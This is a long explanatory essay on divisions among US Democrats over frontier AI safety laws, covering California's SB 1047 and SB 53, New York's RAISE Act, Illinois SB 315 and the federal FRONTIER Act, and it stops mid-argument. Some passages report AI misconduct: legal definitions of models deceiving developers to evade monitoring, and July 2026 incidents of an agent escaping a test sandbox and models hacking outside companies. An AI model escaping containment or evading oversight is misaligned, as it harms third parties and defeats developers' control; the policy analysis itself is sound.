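# How Democrats and Progressives Divided over Frontier AI Safety Policy

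## What frontier AI safety rules ask for, and who makes up the Democratic coalition

Between 2023 and 2026, Democrats in the United States and the unions, donors and advocacy groups that usually side with them came to agree that artificial intelligence needed rules. They disagreed about which danger to address first, how strict the rules should be, and whether Congress or the states should write them. Much of the argument concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Frontier safety rules legally require the companies that develop these models to assess, disclose and limit severe risks.

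"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), and engineers can count the arithmetic steps this takes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 of those steps, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Later rounds of refinement count toward the total. The heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have practically the same thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

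A fixed threshold like this will gradually stop singling out frontier models as more models exceed it. Only a handful do today, but another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, cites analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators anticipated this and told a state agency to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions.

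### Two kinds of danger

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that an AI system will cause mass casualties or other very large-scale harm, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Human extinction is the extreme case. The standard example is a model that gives someone expert help making and releasing a biological weapon. SB 53 defines the term more narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

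Present harms are the damage AI already does, including discrimination, surveillance, fraud, unsafe chatbots, and worse working conditions. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* quotes an example from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who said at a congressional hearing, "AI chatbots are causing children to take their own lives."

Suppose she is right about a particular case, and a teenager has died after months of conversation with a chatbot that runs on a frontier model. One death is far below SB 53's threshold. A hundred such deaths would probably not meet it either, since they would not come from one incident and the chatbot would not have done anything on the law's list. The developer could comply with the law while the harm continued.

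California and Colorado also have rules on automated decision-making, the use of software to help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, both take effect on January 1, 2027. These rules don't address the risk that a company's unreleased model could help an amateur with a pathogen. Two legislators can therefore both campaign on regulating AI and find almost nothing of use in each other's bills.

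### The tools in the bills

Bills on frontier AI repeatedly use four tools: published safety plans with incident reporting, independent audits, liability, and the power to delay or withdraw a model.

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model has become dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It must report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get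 around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law's weak point is that developers choose their own thresholds, so a company can comply by following a lax framework, provided it addresses every topic on the state's list.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to put AI safety duties on large developers. It is the only one of the three that requires them to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the findings. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may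 lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

The Illinois auditor checks each year whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which largely means whether it followed its own plan. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has proposed a framework that, according to The National Law Review, calls for audits before a model's release and enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards. Unlike the Illinois review, these audits could delay a launch.

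Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred. The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make developers liable when their AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. It would leave state law in place. As described, the draft applies regardless of the size of the harm, so liability could serve people worried about one teenager as well as people worried about a pandemic. The Illinois act, by contrast, gives injured people no right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A single $3 million penalty is less than 0.6 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large under the act.

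A power to delay or withdraw a model would be the strongest of these tools, but none of the three state laws requires an official's approval before release. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, wants an independent agency with enforcement authority like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The FDA decides whether a new drug may go on sale and can later withdraw its approval. If El-Sayed wants the AI agency to have the same powers, an AI company would need permission before releasing a model.

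### Biden's order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that tried to deal with both kinds of danger. On catastrophic risk, he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. The companies had to describe how they protected the models' weights and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. On present harms, he directed agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, criminal justice and public benefits, and had the Labor Department write principles for employers that use AI on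 their workers.

The order was broad enough to offer something to each part of the coalition, but it rested on limited legal authority. Biden could direct federal agencies and use powers that Congress had already granted, but he could not create a right to sue or a licensing system, and the reporting duty gave officials no power to stop a release. He also could not bind his successor, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump has since tried to stop states from making their own AI laws. Democrats are separately divided over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. After the repeal, binding frontier rules came from state legislatures.

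### Who shapes a bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). They take control in January 2027 under a president who told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI (Hindustan Times, *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*).

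Elected officials have the most direct influence. A committee chair decides which bills get a hearing and can compel company executives to testify, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. An unhappy Democratic faction has far more power over an AI bill in the Senate than in the House. A House bill needs 218 votes, and Democrats could pass one without any Republicans even if about 40 of their own members voted no. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the leadership needs every Democrat and four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which at full attendance means 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass every year, a route that a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James describes in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take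 Control of Congress* (2026). For now, governors matter as much as anyone in Washington because the binding rules on frontier developers are state laws. Some governors, such as Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, have also courted AI companies for investment.

Donors influence legislation before it comes to a vote, by helping to decide who holds the seat and what a candidate can expect to face in the next campaign. Much of the AI money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, describes two large networks. Leading the Future gets money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and wants one federal law in place of state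 rules. Public First gets money from Anthropic and its staff and wants binding rules for frontier developers. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so AI money may support a Democratic candidate, an opponent, or both.

Unions bring endorsements, campaign workers and specific demands. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human operator in every self-driving truck. The Laborers' International Union, which represents construction workers, wants data centers built with union labor.

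Civil-rights and consumer groups have much less to spend on elections. Gage writes that the "AI Ethics" faction, her nearest equivalent to these groups, has influence but no political spending. Such groups work through testimony, research, lawsuits, and long relationships with legislators who trust them on discrimination and privacy. Think tanks supply model clauses, cost estimates, and reasons for cautious legislators to support a bill.

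In California, an advocacy group can sponsor a bill, which usually means that it brings the idea to a legislator, helps with the drafting and lobbies for votes. The California Legislature (2025) names three sponsors for SB 53: the AI safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Opponents also seek changes to the text. A California Assembly committee analysis of the same bill lists TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, as opposed unless the legislature amended it. The Assembly passed the final version by 45 votes to 7.

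Voters influence bills only indirectly, through elections and polls, and polls give only a rough idea of what they want. The National Law Review cites an October 2026 survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but a senator can't tell from that figure whether they had chatbots, jobs or runaway AI in mind. Data centers are the exception, because residents can sometimes vote on them directly.

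### Five positions

Safety-first Democrats are elected officials who prioritize binding frontier safety rules because they think catastrophic risk is close enough to legislate on now. Innovation-first Democrats prioritize growth, investment and competition with China, and want light or nationally uniform rules. Harms groups are civil-rights, consumer and technology-accountability organizations that want the law to deal first with the damage AI already does to people. Unions judge AI by its effect on jobs, pay and control at work, and they disagree when some unions' members build data centers while other unions' members stand to lose work to AI. The populist left sees AI mainly as a question of corporate power, and talks about jobs, energy bills and billionaires.

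One politician can hold more than one of these positions. Before the midterms, Axios described two main arguments inside the party, one for embracing AI for the sake of jobs and the race with China, and the other for slowing it down because of lost jobs and the resources that data centers consume. Neither argument was about catastrophic risk. Axios placed Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, on the side of slowing down because he had just called for a moratorium on building data centers. By November 2026 he was also telling McQue that he wanted a ban on developing super-intelligent AI.

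## California's SB 1047 in 2024: how Democrats first split in public

The first public fight among Democrats over frontier safety rules was about SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The legislature's Democratic majorities passed it that August. Nine California Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Members of Congress seldom take sides on state bills, and Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, one of the nine, began her letter to Wiener by saying that she rarely did so and had not expected his bill to move so fast.

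### What the bill required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on additional data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

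If a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $130 million, the bill covers it. If a rival spends $110 million but uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations, the bill does not cover its model, even though it cost more than $100 million, because the training run used too few operations. Suppose the first company then publishes its model's weights, and a start-up spends $2 million adapting the model to read hospital records. The start-up has no duties as a developer. If it instead spent $12 million and used 3.5 × 10^25 operations, it would become the developer of a covered model, with the same duties as the company that trained the original.

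Those duties concerned "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other similarly severe harms counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere did not.

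The bill required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full one on request.

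Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The developer made this judgment without needing an official's approval, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. After release, the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident and had to send the attorney general a yearly compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

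Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For the $130 million model, the maximum would be $13 million for a first violation and $39 million for a later one. Both far exceed the maximums in Illinois's 2026 law. The attorney general could also seek damages.

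Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but the legislature would have to fund it later.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes a new state entity to oversee frontier model development. Amendments in August dropped that regulator and kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. They removed perjury charges for false statements to the state and stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties before there was harm or imminent danger. Developers had to take "reasonable care," a more familiar standard in court,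 instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

### Who lined up on each side

A State Senate press release from Wiener lists three sponsors. Two were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, and Encode Justice, a youth organization now called Encode. The third, Economic Security California Action, made a populist argument for the bill, although the bill's text dealt only with catastrophic risk. Its director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable."

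The best-known scientific supporters were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who wrote to state leaders with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it had no licensing system. Elon Musk also endorsed the bill. After the legislature passed it, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, urged Newsom to sign it.

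None of the three sponsors was a union or one of the older civil-rights organizations. A separate bill that year, AB 2930, would have addressed discrimination by automated systems by requiring developers and users of automated decision tools to carry out impact assessments. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also voted for SB 1047, and evidently did not think she had to choose between the two dangers.

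Most of the companies and investors who took a position opposed the bill, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the National Venture Capital Association and OpenAI, which wanted Congress to write the rules. OpenAI's opposition was awkward because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to a Senate committee in 2023, and a license is a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047. Anthropic became more supportive of the bill after the August amendments, according to Fortune (2024).

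Democratic opponents objected to different versions of the bill. Lofgren's letter to Wiener is dated August 7. On August 15 she and seven other House members (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom to veto the bill. An Assembly committee amended and passed it the same day, so their letter addressed the older text. Pelosi issued her statement a day later. Only Lofgren and Eshoo explained in detail why the amendments had not changed their minds, in an August 19 letter to the Assembly Speaker.

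### Start-ups and open-weight models

Several Democratic opponents said they were defending small companies. Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024) that he wanted AI rules to protect workers and address deepfakes and inequality, but that SB 1047 as then written would punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses." Pelosi wanted a law that would let small entrepreneurs and academics dominate AI, "not big tech," according to a California Chamber of Commerce release on Publicnow.

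On August 11, Wiener published his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener 2024), in which he told her that the bill did not apply to start-ups or smaller companies. This was nearly true. The bill had no test of a company's size or revenue, so it would have covered a young company whose investors paid for a $100 million training run. But the venture capital industry had funded more than 4,200 AI start-ups in California since 2020, according to its association, NVCA (2024), and very few of those could have spent that much on one model.

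A better form of the objection is that the bill would harm start-ups through their suppliers. Many small firms build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Lofgren argued in her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. Developers would then stop publishing weights, and the small firms would lose the models they relied on. Wiener's point about start-ups does not address this harm, because it would come from a larger company's decision.

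The amended bill supports part of Lofgren's argument. It required developers' tests to account for changes that other people might make to a model, including removing its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it or cut off a dangerous user, but a company that has published the weights cannot get them back. A company planning to publish weights would therefore have needed more confidence in the model's safety before release, and some might have decided to keep their weights private.

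Other provisions limited the effect. The developer owed reasonable care and did not have to guarantee that nobody would misuse the model. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model took over responsibility for its safety. The bill is less clear about cheaper modifications, apparently because of a drafting error. Its definition of a "derivative" mentions fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy stripped of its safeguards for a few thousand dollars seems to fall outside the definition, and the original developer's liability would then have depended on whether its own model had "materially enabled" the harm.

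Nobody could say how many developers would have stopped publishing weights. Lofgren mentioned Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe, which shows that a large company will withhold a product because of government rules. But European rules differ from SB 1047, so the example is weak evidence of how Meta would have reacted to Wiener's bill.

Lofgren was wrong about what she called the kill switch, at least for open models. She wrote that developers would have to be able to turn off their systems at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could switch off. The bill required developers to be able to stop training and shut down copies they controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. Her worry does apply to models that start-ups rent from a developer, though those start-ups already depend on the developer to keep serving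 them.

She also warned that companies might leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) raised a harder problem, which was that someone could publish a dangerous model's weights in another state and Californians could then download them. On Wiener's reading, the bill would still have covered that developer if it did any business in California, but it would not have covered a foreign developer with no business there.

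### How much evidence a law needs

Lofgren also wrote in her letter that she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could help cause mass casualties, and that there were no standardized tests that would let a developer find out with confidence. Wiener replied that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that their models might help people make biological weapons.

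Lofgren and Wiener could both be right. She wanted evidence that models had caused or could cause these harms, and he offered predictions from people who had tested models and expected them to improve. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. If a model's ability to help make a pathogen becomes obvious only after its release, a legislature that waits for proof will act too late. But if the predictions are wrong, companies will have paid for tests and audits that found nothing. I find Wiener's position stronger on testing than on liability. A duty to test would have produced some of the evidence that Lofgren said was missing, while the bill's liability rules would have applied before anyone had agreed on how to do the tests.

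The state's timetable supports Lofgren's complaint about timing. Audits were to begin in January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to issue the rules for them, so the first audits might have taken place without rules. She overstated the problem when she wrote that firms would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. The bill told developers to "consider" such guidance, and NIST had published a draft in July 2024.

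Lofgren also objected that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes and misinformation but said other laws should. Wiener listed nine other AI bills before the legislature that session, on topics such as election deepfakes and sexual images, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too. Business groups still found Lofgren's argument useful. Two days after her letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her and criticized the bill for neglecting misinformation.

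### Whether a state should act at all

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, including its privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act. They thought AI was different because it crosses borders, only the federal government can negotiate with other countries, and the United States could lose its lead over China. To prevent people from using AI to make weapons, they preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make them. These controls would work whichever AI model the weapon-maker used, including a foreign one, but they would not prevent cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered.

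Wiener answered that Congress had passed no major technology law for decades, apart from the TikTok ban. SB 1047 would not have stopped Congress from acting, since federal law could preempt it. The two House members were therefore asking California to wait for Congress when their own party did not control the House. Waiting looked safer then than it does now because Biden's order was still in force.

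### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Some accounts give the Senate vote as 32 to 1, which was the result of its first vote in May.

In committee, the bill depended on Democratic votes. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records five Democrats in favor on May 16 and two Republicans not voting. Three more Republicans did not vote in an Assembly committee in June. The Assembly floor vote split less neatly by party. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the yes votes. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats, and at least 16 of them did not vote for Wiener's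 bill. A bill needs 41 yes votes to pass the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no and attracts less attention.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarizes his main reason as the bill's focus on a model's size and cost instead of the risks of how people use it. The bill would not cover a small model used for high-stakes decisions, while a large model doing harmless work would have to meet all its requirements.

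The first half of this criticism is right about a real gap. From 2027 the state could have changed the number of computing operations above which the bill covered a model, but the $100 million minimum was in the statute and would have risen with inflation. If computing prices halved, a new model identical to the $130 million one would cost $65 million to train, and the bill would not cover it. The second half is weaker, because the developer of a harmless large model would have had to pay for paperwork and audits but would have faced little risk of a penalty. Newsom cannot have objected to all size thresholds, since SB 53, which he signed a year later, has them too.

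Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue belonged to the federal government. She had access to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) shows the two sitting together at the Democratic convention, a few days after she had asked him to veto the bill. But his stated reason concerned the size of the models, which was not the main complaint in her letters, so it does not show that she persuaded him. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

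### Money, family and Pelosi's opposition

Supporters of the bill suspected that Pelosi had unstated motives, possibly involving her House seat. Fortune (2024), citing Politico, reported that Wiener was interested in the seat and might one day run against Pelosi's daughter Christine. Pelosi told KQED that her position "has nothing to do with elections." Even if a family rivalry influenced Pelosi, it would not explain why eight other Democrats, most of whom had no stake in her seat, had already taken the same position.

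The other theory is that the industry bought the opposition. Companies did lobby hard. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator had all registered lobbyists, according to Fortune. Gandhi complained that the House members' letter echoed industry talking points, but similar wording is weak evidence of who influenced whom. The L.A. Area Chamber's statement repeats Lofgren's sentence about nonexistent NIST guidance almost word for word, and it came out two days after her letter, so the business group was apparently copying her.

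The influence of campaign money is also hard to separate from that of geography. Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and Pelosi all represented the Bay Area, where AI companies employ many of their constituents, and a representative might defend those companies without receiving donations from them. Wiener also represented San Francisco but took the opposite position. Eshoo and Cárdenas were leaving Congress at the end of 2024 and had no next campaign to fund, though loyalty to past donors or hopes of a later job could still have influenced them.

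Public letters and statements show what these Democrats argued, in enough detail to check against the bill. These sources cannot show what lobbyists said in private, or whether Pelosi would have supported the bill if Wiener had not wanted her seat. Better evidence of industry influence would be a member who changed position after a large donation, or a comparison of how members with and without industry money voted across many bills.

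After SB 1047 was vetoed, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and the House members who had asked for the veto. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group asked them to lead on passing the parts of the bill they had praised, including whistleblower protections, as federal law.

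## Democrats who want binding safety law for frontier developers

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, safety-first Democrats kept making the central argument for the bill, that a company should not be the only judge of whether its model is safe. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026) claimed that the midterms supported this argument, writing that "Americans are done letting AI companies set the rules and grade their own homework."

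The complaint that developers grade their own homework is about a conflict of interest. A developer earns money by releasing a model and loses money by delaying it, while most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The developer also controls the evidence, because it chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Even if nobody lies, engineers facing a launch date will tend to read an ambiguous result in the model's favor.

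These Democrats do not trust voluntary safety promises because frontier developers compete with each other. Suppose two companies each think their next model needs eight more weeks of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Each might accept the delay if it knew the other had to accept it too, but neither can bind its rival, and either can rewrite its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A law that covers both companies lets each finish testing without losing customers to the other for waiting.

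Two incidents in July 2026 provided some evidence for the argument. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Both cases show that a company's own precautions can fail before it releases anything. They are much weaker evidence about competition, since neither company blamed commercial haste.

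Trahan also disputes the claim that safety rules will give China the lead in AI. She writes that California's frontier law has been in force since January 2026 and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. Eleven months is a short test, though, and the law requires little. Her example shows that light rules do not drive companies away, but not what SB 1047 would have done.

### What three states passed

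In July 2025, Wiener amended SB 53 to match an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. The report stressed transparency and incident reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener left out SB 1047's audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but he kept whistleblower protections and a plan for the public computing cluster. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

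New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblymember, co-sponsored it. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Violations could cost $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

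In December 2025 the newsletter Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's. She signed the original on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

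Hochul had a point that the standard was vague, since a company could not know in advance how much risk a court would call unreasonable. Legislators could have addressed that by defining the standard more closely, so vagueness alone does not explain why the amendments removed the ban on risky releases altogether.

New York's law still includes some things that California's lacks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final text preserved several provisions of the original, and the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules. The department could therefore tighten the requirements without a new vote. Bores ran for Congress on a platform that covered children's safety, privacy, deepfakes, data centers and jobs as well as frontier models, according to Axios' *Democrats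 run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*, and pro-AI super PACs targeted him for his part in the RAISE Act.

Illinois took most of its text from the other two states and added the annual outside audit. Lawmakers there estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Few companies would find it practical to run a separate safety program for those states.

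| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety protocol; report incidents within 72 hours; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers |
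| Outside audit | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | Superseded in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

New York's current penalty, as given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, is a thirtieth of what a repeat offender would have faced under the bill the legislature passed.

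In September 2026 California turned to regulating AI auditors with SB 813 and AB 1405. Both bills began in 2025 as proposals, SB 813 for the state to recognize private bodies that would check AI developers' safety work, and AB 1405 for a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Trahan wrote in December that California would "soon be certifying the independent evaluators who work directly with frontier AI labs." Anyone can call themselves an AI safety auditor today, so Illinois's requirement will be more useful if a state has vetted the auditors.

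### Trahan's federal bill

Before turning to frontier AI, Trahan wrote bills to open social media platforms to outside scrutiny. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, immediately rejected it, saying it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

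Trahan and Obernolte then rewrote the frontier provisions and introduced them separately on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it by its release and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, which has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, which has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must accept continuing assessment by an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

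In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, as in Illinois. In the continuing assessment, the verifier judges whether the framework, and everything else the company does about catastrophic risk, is good enough, so that judgment isn't left to the developer. A company that perfectly followed a lax plan would pass the audit but could fail the assessment.

A verifier must report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the company to stop or restrict development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final one 90,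 with renewals. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully breaks one can go to prison for up to ten years.

These powers go well beyond anything in the state laws. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but warned that it might satisfy neither safety advocates nor the industry. Four features of the bill deserve more concern than they have received.

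A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model that would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster would probably have stopped it.

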